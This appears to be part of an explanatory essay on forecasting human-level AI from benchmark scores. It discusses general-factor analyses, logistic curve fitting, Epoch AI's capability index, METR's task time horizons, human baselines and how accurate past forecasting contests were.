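Psychologists can test thousands of people who grew up in different homes, but many language models are closely related. Of the 29 models that Burnell, Hao and colleagues studied, 17 came from OpenAI or Cohere, and many were the same design in several sizes. Even rival companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet, use similar designs and copy one another's successful methods.

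Ilić and Gignac tried to remove near-copies. They cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, in the last round by discarding models of the same size with similar names. The results barely changed between their larger and smaller samples, so near-copies are unlikely to have created the general factor. But removing near-copies does not make the remaining models independent. If almost all of them learned from the same websites, a subject that those websites cover well will be easy for most models, and scores on two such subjects may rise together for that reason alone.

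A pattern across 591 language models is good evidence about the next language model that developers build in the same way. Despite the large sample, it is much weaker evidence about a machine with a new design or a different kind of training.

### What the samples leave out

The samples consist almost entirely of models that developers built to do many things, and adding even one specialist can turn one factor into two. Suppose the invented table also included a chess engine that scored 0 in law, 0 in mathematics and 100 in chess puzzles. The correlation between law and chess would fall from 0.88 to exactly 0. The first component's share would drop from 93% to 67%, and nearly all of the rest would go to a second component.

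A program that predicts protein shapes would have a similar effect if the tests included that kind of biology. Epoch AI warns that its general capability index, which combines many benchmarks, may give highly specialised models low scores even when they are very capable in their own domain.

Leaving out chess engines is reasonable when the question is how general-purpose models will develop. But it means the general factor results partly from which machines developers now choose to build, since a similar study in 1997 would have had to include the chess machine Deep Blue.

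The tests are also a narrow selection. Researchers need scores for many models, so they use benchmarks that a computer can mark. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from a single exam, MMLU, and some pairs had correlations of 0.98 or more. None tested vision, short-term memory or speed, because the database they used had no such tests. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of his main analysis because including it would have cut his sample from 96 to at most 66. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own strong general factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

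These methods can miss a gap even when a test for it exists. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores do not vary, so their correlation with other scores cannot be calculated and the researcher has to drop the test. Factor analysis can therefore find only the abilities on which models already differ. It misses any weakness they all share, which may be the most important one for a forecaster waiting for the slowest domain to reach human level.

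### Why a common factor need not be a common cause

Large supermarkets often have better bread and better fish than small shops, because they can spend more on each. Across many shops, the quality of the bread and the fish would be strongly correlated. But hiring a better baker does not improve a shop's fish.

AI companies could produce a general factor in the same way. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would have similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

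There is some evidence that machine abilities rise together and some that they improve separately. Early large language models learned to predict text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks, as one would expect if improving one ability improved the rest. But developers now spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if abilities rose together. Epoch AI notes that such training might still improve many other abilities, so the spending does not settle the question.

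Correlations across models cannot settle it either, because they describe differences between models, not what happens inside one. A better test is to change a single model and see which of its abilities change. Burnell, Hao and colleagues' data include something close to this: scores for the smallest GPT-3 model and for a version of the same size that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version scored about 3.5 standard deviations lower on language modelling but almost the same on comprehension and reasoning. In people, too, brain damage can destroy one ability and spare others, even though those abilities are correlated across the population.

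The difference between the two worlds matters most when spending changes. In the deep world, a forecaster could expect progress on coding to bring progress on neglected tasks too, but in the contingent world machines could stay far below the human level at a task no customer pays for while improving at everything else.

### Predicting one domain from another

A forecaster does not always need to know why two abilities move together. If they have done so across many similar models, one can help predict the other in the next such model, just as bread quality would help predict fish quality in a new supermarket.

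Ruan and colleagues tested this with agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they worked out how simple benchmark scores related to success on these tasks, and then accurately predicted GPT-4's performance. GPT-4 already existed, so this was a check against results they had set aside, not a forecast. Still, it showed that the relationship held for a much stronger model than any they had used to find it.

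Zhu ran a similar test with four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, hiding each in turn and predicting its scores. Release date and scale explained 46% of the differences between models, a simple average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. The small advantage of three factors over the average reversed when he used a different family of statistical methods. The eleven benchmarks included the other three work benchmarks, so he did not test whether academic exams alone could predict work scores.

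One average can therefore replace much of a battery of tests when the missing test resembles the others and the new model resembles the old ones. It can be used to estimate a score that nobody has measured yet, or to show that a reported score is suspiciously high. But it doesn't imply that every domain will reach human level on the same date, because correlations don't measure how high scores are or how fast they rise. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one component explained 90% of the variance, yet scores rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and by 34 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. A forecaster still needs a separate trend and human baseline for each domain.

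There is much less reason to extend the pattern to untested domains. On Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 at mathematics but not at long-term memory, so anyone who assumed that all abilities rise together would have wrongly predicted gains in both.

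## How are scores turned into a date?

The best scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-curve over time. They stay near zero while almost every question is too hard, climb steeply as models become able to answer most of the questions, and flatten when only the hardest or faulty ones are left. To get a date, a forecaster has to fit this curve, or find a scale on which progress is closer to a straight line, and then decide which point on the curve or line represents human level.

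### Fitting a single benchmark

The usual S-curve is the logistic function,

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where s is the score as a fraction of the maximum, t is the date, t₀ is the date when the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steeply it climbs. The forecaster converts each score to its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). This turns the S-curve into a straight line, which the forecaster extends to the log-odds of the human baseline.

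Suppose the human baseline is 90%, and the best machine scores 1% one year and 2% the next. A straight line through the raw scores would take another 88 years to reach the baseline, but the S-curve would take 8.7. If the machine had scored 3% in the second year, the S-curve would take only 5.1 years. On a test with 100 questions, one lucky guess would bring the date forward by more than three and a half years.

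If the scores are instead 40% and 60%, the S-curve reaches 90% in 2.2 years, and one more correct answer in the second year changes this by only two months. The date is least certain before the steep part of the curve begins. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same difficulty in forecasting language models' scores.

The curve also needs the right minimum and maximum. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns about 25%, so a model that scores 28% is still on the flat part at the bottom of the curve. Faulty questions, like those in SWE-bench Verified, lower the maximum, so a curve that levels off at 100% will give dates for scores that no model can reach without cheating.

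By the time the curve is easy to fit, the benchmark is close to saturation. Developers then write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay about METR's work, points out that this leaves many short trend lines instead of a long one. In 2013 a forecaster could perhaps have estimated speech-recognition scores for 2015, but couldn't have told from those scores that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Nor can anyone forecast how the models of 2035 will score on tests that haven't been written yet.

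### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, get round the short series by combining many benchmarks into a capability scale, which gives every model and every benchmark a position on the same line. They assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The S-curve σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

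The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and models go quickly from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a model half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 18% and a model half a unit above it scores 82%. With a slope of 1, the same two models score 38% and 62%.

This is like chess ratings, which predict a result from the difference between two players' ratings, except that the model's opponent is a test. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link them. Suppose three models have these scores, and both tests have a slope of 2.

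| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | – |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | – | 50% |

On the old test, A is 0.5 units below the difficulty and B is 1 unit above it, so B is 1.5 units more capable than A. On the new test, B is 1 unit below the difficulty and C is level with it. C is therefore 2.5 units more capable than A, and the new test is 2 units harder than the old one. Without B, we could not use the scores to compare A with C.

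The slopes are unknown too, so a computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, searching for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to link the benchmarks. They did not give the computer any release dates, so the method does not force capability to rise steadily over time.

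The scores alone do not determine the scale. The predictions depend on C and D only through their difference, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. So would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore give one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande is the set of pronoun puzzles that Sakaguchi's team had used for training. Its difficulty sets the zero point of the scale, and its slope sets the size of a unit.

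On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend line is long enough to extrapolate because old benchmarks separate the weak models and new ones separate the strong models.

One number per model is enough to predict scores well on most benchmarks. Where a benchmark had more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. But on SWE-bench Verified, they were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. Using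 the general trend to forecast a coding milestone would probably give too late a date, since the company that specialises in coding is likely to reach it first.

Most models score near zero on the hardest benchmarks, so the computer has data from only the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates how hard these benchmarks are, which would make forecasts of when models will pass them too late. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because mathematics would count twice if someone split a mathematics test in half and entered the halves separately.

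### Measuring tasks by human working time

A capability of 2.65 has no obvious meaning outside the scale. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its units are hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits an S-curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

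P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as the one for the capability scale, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people instead of inferring it from the scores of other models.

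An agent with a two-hour horizon may have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time people take, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed.

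METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, and fits a straight line. It found that this exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejected an S-curve because it had seen no sign that growth was slowing. The left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in data from that side alone can produce very different estimates of the maximum.

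The first four horizons in the table come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
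| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew sixtyfold in the 21 months between o1 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports. If that rate continues, the horizon would reach a working month (160 hours) in about April 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in about May 2028.

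These dates are for a 50% chance of success on tasks like METR's, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Requiring a higher success rate makes the dates later. For example, if an agent's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, reaching the same horizon at 80% takes 2.3 more doublings, so each date is about eight months later.

Although human working time has no upper limit, a set of tasks can only measure ability up to the level of its hardest tasks. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, to find the point between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of how much further the model's ability went. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's 12-hour estimate. She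 adds that METR has fewer very long tasks, and that it guesses how long they take humans more often than it does for shorter tasks. The two ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate.

METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks. The times people would need for these new tasks are partly estimates, so the newest points on the line are based on weaker measurements than the older ones.

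Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people may not make it equally harder for machines. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that they do. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for machines as tasks that take people 30. Beyond that range, difficulty rose with human time roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

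Leading models crossed most of the easy stretch in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. Their horizon grew tenfold in that time, but some of the growth came from the tasks rather than from the models. A trend that includes this period may therefore overstate how fast the models improved.

### Converting capability into hours

Ho and colleagues connected the two measures by comparing models that had both. They used about 60% of these models to find the relationship and the rest to check it:

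time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The capability scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The typical single benchmark explained 62%, so combining benchmarks helped.

For GPT-5, C is 2.65, so the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20, and exp(5.20) is about 181 minutes, or three hours. METR's page gives 2 hours and 17 minutes, while Lee, who wrote after METR had enlarged its set of tasks, gives three hours. The conversion is therefore about as accurate as the measurements it approximates.

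At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, every year, so it doubles about every four months. Ho and colleagues write five months in their main text, but the calculation in their footnote gives four. The confidence interval for the trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months.

The horizon grows exponentially with capability, so a small error in capability produces a large error in hours. If C is wrong by 0.1, the horizon changes by a factor of exp(0.369), or about 1.45. For GPT-5, a capability of 2.75 instead of 2.65 would mean a horizon of more than four hours instead of three. The same error shifts the forecast date by only about two months, because models gain 0.1 units in about that time.

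But errors in the slope grow with time. Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years, to October 2028, and got a capability of around 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into their formula gives about 1,900 hours. That is 11 weeks at 24 hours a day, or 48 weeks of 40 hours, so any comparison with a human job depends on which kind of week the forecast uses.

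The interval is also too narrow. Its upper end is about 11.5 times its lower end, and uncertainty in the slope alone could produce nearly all of that spread. The interval therefore barely allows for a change in the trend or for errors in the conversion, which Ho and colleagues estimated using models with horizons of a few hours at most.

### Where the two measures stand in late 2026

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a continuously updated version of the capability scale. It scales and shifts the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum. When it began, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

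In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had 154 points, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Epoch AI estimates recent progress at 14 points a year, and that the rate is 16.4 on a version OpenAI calculates internally. At Epoch AI's rate, the best score would reach about 168 by November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names the two models in its title as the current leaders.

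An index of 168 is 18 points above GPT-5, or 3.6 doublings, which turns GPT-5's three hours into about 36 hours, close to METR's work week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which criticises such estimates, reports a similar figure of 30 to 40 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, got it using Anthropic's own capability index.

The rule of 5 points per doubling comes from METR's earlier results, so the index and the time horizon are not independent measurements, and their agreement is less impressive than it looks. It does suggest that the relationship between them has held as the horizon grew from hours to days.

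Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever new results arrive, so an old model's score can change without a new test. Scores saved last year are therefore not directly comparable with this year's. Individual scores are also uncertain enough that a single new record is poor evidence that the trend has changed. Gemini 3 Pro's interval, for example, is about 7 points wide, or half a year of progress.

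### Placing people on the scale

Even a perfect trend gives no date until the forecaster decides where human level is. On the capability scale, the waiting time is

years left = (C_human − C_now) / rate of progress.

Suppose human level is a score of 4.0. Starting from GPT-5's 2.65, machines would reach it in two years at the fastest rate in the confidence interval and three years at the slowest. But if human level might be anywhere between 3.5 and 5.0, the wait at the central rate ranges from 1.5 to 4.3 years. Uncertainty about the human score can easily affect the forecast more than uncertainty about the rate of progress.

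People can be placed on the capability scale by treating them as one more model and entering their scores, but they score so near the maximum that a few careless mistakes determine whether they land above or below the machine. WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so a score of s on it corresponds to a capability of ln(s / (1 − s)). If adults get 95%, as they do on Levesque's original pronoun puzzles, their capability is 2.94, which is above GPT-5's. If they get 93%, it is 2.59, which is below GPT-5's.

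Other benchmarks would put the same people at a very different point on the scale. The online workers who took MMLU did worse than GPT-3, a far weaker model than GPT-5. So an ordinary adult might rank below GPT-3 on academic questions and level with GPT-5 on pronouns. The scale works for models because those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, in a predictable order. People have a different pattern of strengths, so no single value of C describes them. An average of their scores would depend mostly on how many exams and how many easy puzzles the scale contained.

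Time horizons avoid some of this because they are measured in human working time, but they depend just as much on which people are timed. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If typical programmers are slower, a task that METR counts as two hours might take them four, and machines would have a longer horizon when measured against their times.

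Comparing machines with people who know the work, by contrast, makes the date later. METR likens its contractors to new employees, who don't know the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports estimates that a specialist who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 40-hour horizon would be 4 hours of the specialist's time. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so machines would match a given amount of the specialist's work about a year later than METR's trend implies.

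Time limits can move the baseline by a similar amount. Suppose experts score 60% on a set of problems in an hour and 80% in a day. If machines gain ten percentage points a year, the forecast date of human level is two years later with the one-day score than with the one-hour score. Equal time limits tend to favour machines, because they work faster, but a one-day limit is closer to how people solve hard problems.

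The forecaster must also decide which tools people may use. METR generally gives its contractors the same resources as the agents. People taking an exam might have a calculator, a search engine or nothing. Because many professionals now use AI at work, a realistic baseline might include an AI assistant, but then the human score would rise with every new model, and machines working alone might never catch up. A forecast of when machines will match people therefore needs a baseline of people working without AI, even if such people become harder to find.

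Hong's study used another baseline, the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. None of the six models she tested met it, not even the two with the highest scores on the index. A record general capability score therefore may not show whether a machine has reached any particular human standard.

### How wide is the human range?

People differ so much that human level is better treated as a range than a point. A forecaster can estimate when machines will enter the range and when they will leave it. The time between the two dates is the width of the range divided by the rate of progress.

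Chess is the clearest example. Grace's article for AI Impacts uses a range of about 2,000 Elo points between weak and strong players. Programs gained 47 points a year between Mac Hack and Belle. At that rate, crossing the range should take about 43 years, which is close to the four decades they needed. Someone who announced human-level chess when a program first beat a beginner would have been forty years too early if they meant the level of champions.

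Grace found similarly gradual progress in Go, and in 2015 she thought translation and driving were following the same path. The exceptions, where machines crossed the human range within years, were mostly easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic and simple board games. She argued that combining many narrow skills would not speed up progress much, because each skill would cross the human range at a different time.

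She also gave reasons why general AI might improve faster. Chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power, whereas she calculated, very roughly by her own account, that a human brain of twice the size might gain about 300. If AI gained as much from each doubling as brains seem to, and computing power doubled every two years, machines would gain 150 points a year and cross the same range in 13 years. Her estimate relies on the weak link between brain size and intelligence in people and on an unsupported figure from a chess book, so it is better as an illustration than as a forecast.

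Language models have crossed some human ranges faster than chess programs did. On MMLU, they went from just above online workers in 2020 to just below experts in 2024. But we can't assume that the crossing will take four years in every domain, or forty as it did in chess.

### Waiting for the slowest domain

If human level means matching people in every domain of a test battery, the forecaster must estimate a date for each domain and use the latest. Extrapolating the average score instead usually gives a much earlier date. Suppose the human baseline is 100 in each of three domains, and machines have these scores at the start of 2027.

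| Domain | Score | Gain per year | Reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 130 | 20 | Mid-2025 |
| Vision | 80 | 10 | Start of 2029 |
| Long-term memory | 30 | 10 | Start of 2034 |
| Average | 80 | 13.3 | Mid-2028 |

The average reaches the human baseline five and a half years before long-term memory does. At that point, mathematics is at 160 and memory is at 45, so the average describes neither. Mathematics also contributes half of the average's growth, although it passed the human baseline long ago.

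One remedy is to stop counting points above the baseline, as Hendrycks and colleagues do by capping each domain's score. The average in this example is then 70 at the start of 2027 and reaches 100 only when memory does, in 2034. But a forecaster who used 90 as the threshold would still be three years early, because the capped average reaches 90 at the start of 2031.

METR found exponential trends in other kinds of work besides software, but with different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A domain whose horizon is a thousandth of software's needs about ten doublings to reach software's current level. That takes three years at one doubling every 3.6 months, or six years at half that speed.

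Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can reveal uneven progress between models. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general score suggests. However, Epoch AI adjusts these indexes to the same level as the general one, so equal scores in two domains don't mean a model is equally close to human level in both.

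Uncertainty pushes the final date back further. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of three domains has a 50% chance of reaching human level by 2030. If the domains progress independently, the chance that all three reach it by then is 0.5³, or 12.5%. For ten domains, it is about one in a thousand. If the same advances drive every domain, so that all arrive early or all arrive late, the chance stays near 50%. The forecast therefore depends on whether machine abilities rise together because of a shared cause. Correlations between benchmarks have not settled this question.

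The domain that decides the date is also likely to have the least useful data. Machines tend to be furthest behind where their scores are still on the flat part of the S-curve, where one more correct answer can move the forecast by years. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and a line through two zeros never reaches the human baseline. A forecaster would need an easier memory test, which current models can partly pass, before getting any date from test scores.

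## How accurate have forecasts from test scores been?

A forecast of a test score is easy to check once its date arrives. One can measure the error in points or in time, but time matters more here because a forecast of human-level AI is a date. In 2021, forecasters overestimated by about three years how long machines would need on one new mathematics test. Forecasts for 2025 missed by a few months at most. In 2026, one leading company's scores rose about twice as fast as their earlier trend.

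### A contest with cash prizes

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Entrants predicted what the record scores on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU, the exam in academic subjects, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best machine then scored 6.9%.

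| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the machine | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance. The forecasters had expected machines to score 52% on MATH in June 2025, but machines reached that score about three years early. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was aggressive.

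The result depended heavily on the closing date. Google published its language model Minerva, which raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the contest closed. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The average entrant stood to win only about $80 per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which did not face that limit. It gave roughly a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% by 2026.

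Some forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared several groups' forecasts for June 2023, when the MATH record was 69.6%. The Hypermind forecasters got MATH about right but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated at the time that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. He had registered his own forecasts by then, and both results fell near the middle of his range. He ranked himself about equal with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and ranked Hypermind last.

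His reasoning was less accurate than his numbers. He had predicted most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He also hadn't considered that the next record might come from a system with less mathematical training than Minerva, which is what happened. The first mistake lowered his forecast and the second raised it.

### The 2022 tournament

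The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in a field such as AI or climate, or "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI tests, including whether a machine would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Machines did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

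| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Steinhardt noticed early on that in the tournament's first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva had just reached 50%, but many of the superforecasters seem not to have known. They raised their forecasts in a later round.

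The four misses aren't independent evidence, because progress in language models drove them all. A forecaster who underestimated that progress would have been wrong on all four.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that experts are better forecasters in general. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecast was less accurate. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The AI experts may have done better partly because people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI.

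Neither group's typical member beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts helped a good deal, but still didn't beat the formula. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who forecasts from test scores, but the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the formula did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that, unlike MATH scores, change slowly.

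### Predicting scores with a formula

A forecaster can also fit a curve to test scores, instead of asking people, and check it on models left out of the fit. David Owen of Epoch AI did this in 2024, basing his predictions on the amount of computation used to train each model. For models trained with ten times as much computation as those in the fit, his predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a collection of hard language tasks, and by about 18 points for individual tasks.

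Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks because errors on different tasks can cancel out. But a forecaster who wants to know when the slowest domain will reach human level must predict that domain's scores alone. If those scores rise by ten points a year, an error of 18 points shifts the forecast date by almost two years.

Companies have since stopped publishing how much computation they use. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, therefore looked for a method that needs only a model's release date. They compared six methods on 38 language models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the record scores of newer ones. Predicting a score directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. A two-step approach did better. It used a straight line to predict a model's general capability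 from its release date, then an S-curve to predict its score from that capability. The typical error fell to 8.2 points when the measure of capability was the first principal component of benchmark scores, and to 9.5 points when it was ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. These figures are rough, because few models in the sample had set a record.

Pimpale and colleagues then used the chatbot ratings to forecast three benchmarks for January 2026. Around the same time, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about the same benchmarks and two others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the results, so readers can compare the forecasts from the curves with those from the survey.

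| Benchmark | Fitted curves | Median person | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

On the first two benchmarks, the fitted curves and the human forecasters made nearly the same mistakes. On RE-Bench, the forecasters did much better. The fitted curve put machines well below the human experts at the start of 2026, but machines had already passed them by then. The curve was likely to be too low because it was based on models running in simple harnesses. Nobody had published scores from better harnesses.

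The forecasters missed by an average of about 10 points on the four benchmarks with percentage scores. Scores now rise so fast that a miss of 10 points amounts to a short time, though it may not look much better than the misses in the 2021 forecasts. The record on Cybench rose by 47 points in a year, and at that rate the largest miss, 20 points, equals about five months of progress.

Forecasters can also overestimate scores, as they did when they predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents argued that companies were working hard on this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is puzzled that the score wasn't closer to 90%. Faulty questions may be the reason, since OpenAI's later audit suggests they limit scores to about 84%. Epoch AI doubts this explanation because other analyses found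 fewer faults and because 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model, though some of those models may have seen the answers.

Forecasters can also use a language model to predict test scores. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted scores from written descriptions of the tests, without running them. Its average error was just under 15 points. It was more reliable at guessing which part of a benchmark would be harder, which could help researchers choose what to test but doesn't predict when machines will reach human level.

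### The ARC-AGI-3 line

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% three months earlier. Alberto, the commentator who predicted saturation by the end of the year, extended the line on a chart without specifying its shape, which greatly affects the forecast.

A straight line through the two scores rises by about 2.5 points a month. It would reach 18% in November 2026 and the saturation level of 90% in the spring of 2029. An S-curve through the same two scores would reach 82% in November 2026 and 90% by about the start of December.

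Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in ARC Prize's standard harness that November, at 81.2%. The S-curve forecast of the score was almost exactly right, and the benchmark was still slightly short of saturation at the end of the month. But GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness in September, so by that measure the forecast was about three months too late.

Some of this accuracy was luck. If GPT-5.5 had scored 1% instead of 0.43%, the same S-curve would have reached 90% about two months later. ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula also makes a sudden late rise more likely than on most benchmarks.

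Alberto was less successful at predicting how the scores would rise. He thought GPT-5.6 understood the games but failed to carry out long plans, so reaching 50% would now depend on better software around the model (a "harness") rather than on a more intelligent model. Better harnesses did help GPT-5.6 a great deal, but GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in the standard harness, which had not been improved for it.

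### When the line itself bends

Forecasters who use a capability scale or METR's time horizon usually assume a constant rate of progress. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubles every seven months. It added that the doubling time might have been only three to five months since 2024, but it had just six data points for this. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an article about METR's 2026 update, the newer data confirmed the faster rate, which is about tenfold growth a year.

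If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, it would have reached a 40-hour work week in October 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September 2026, 13 months sooner.

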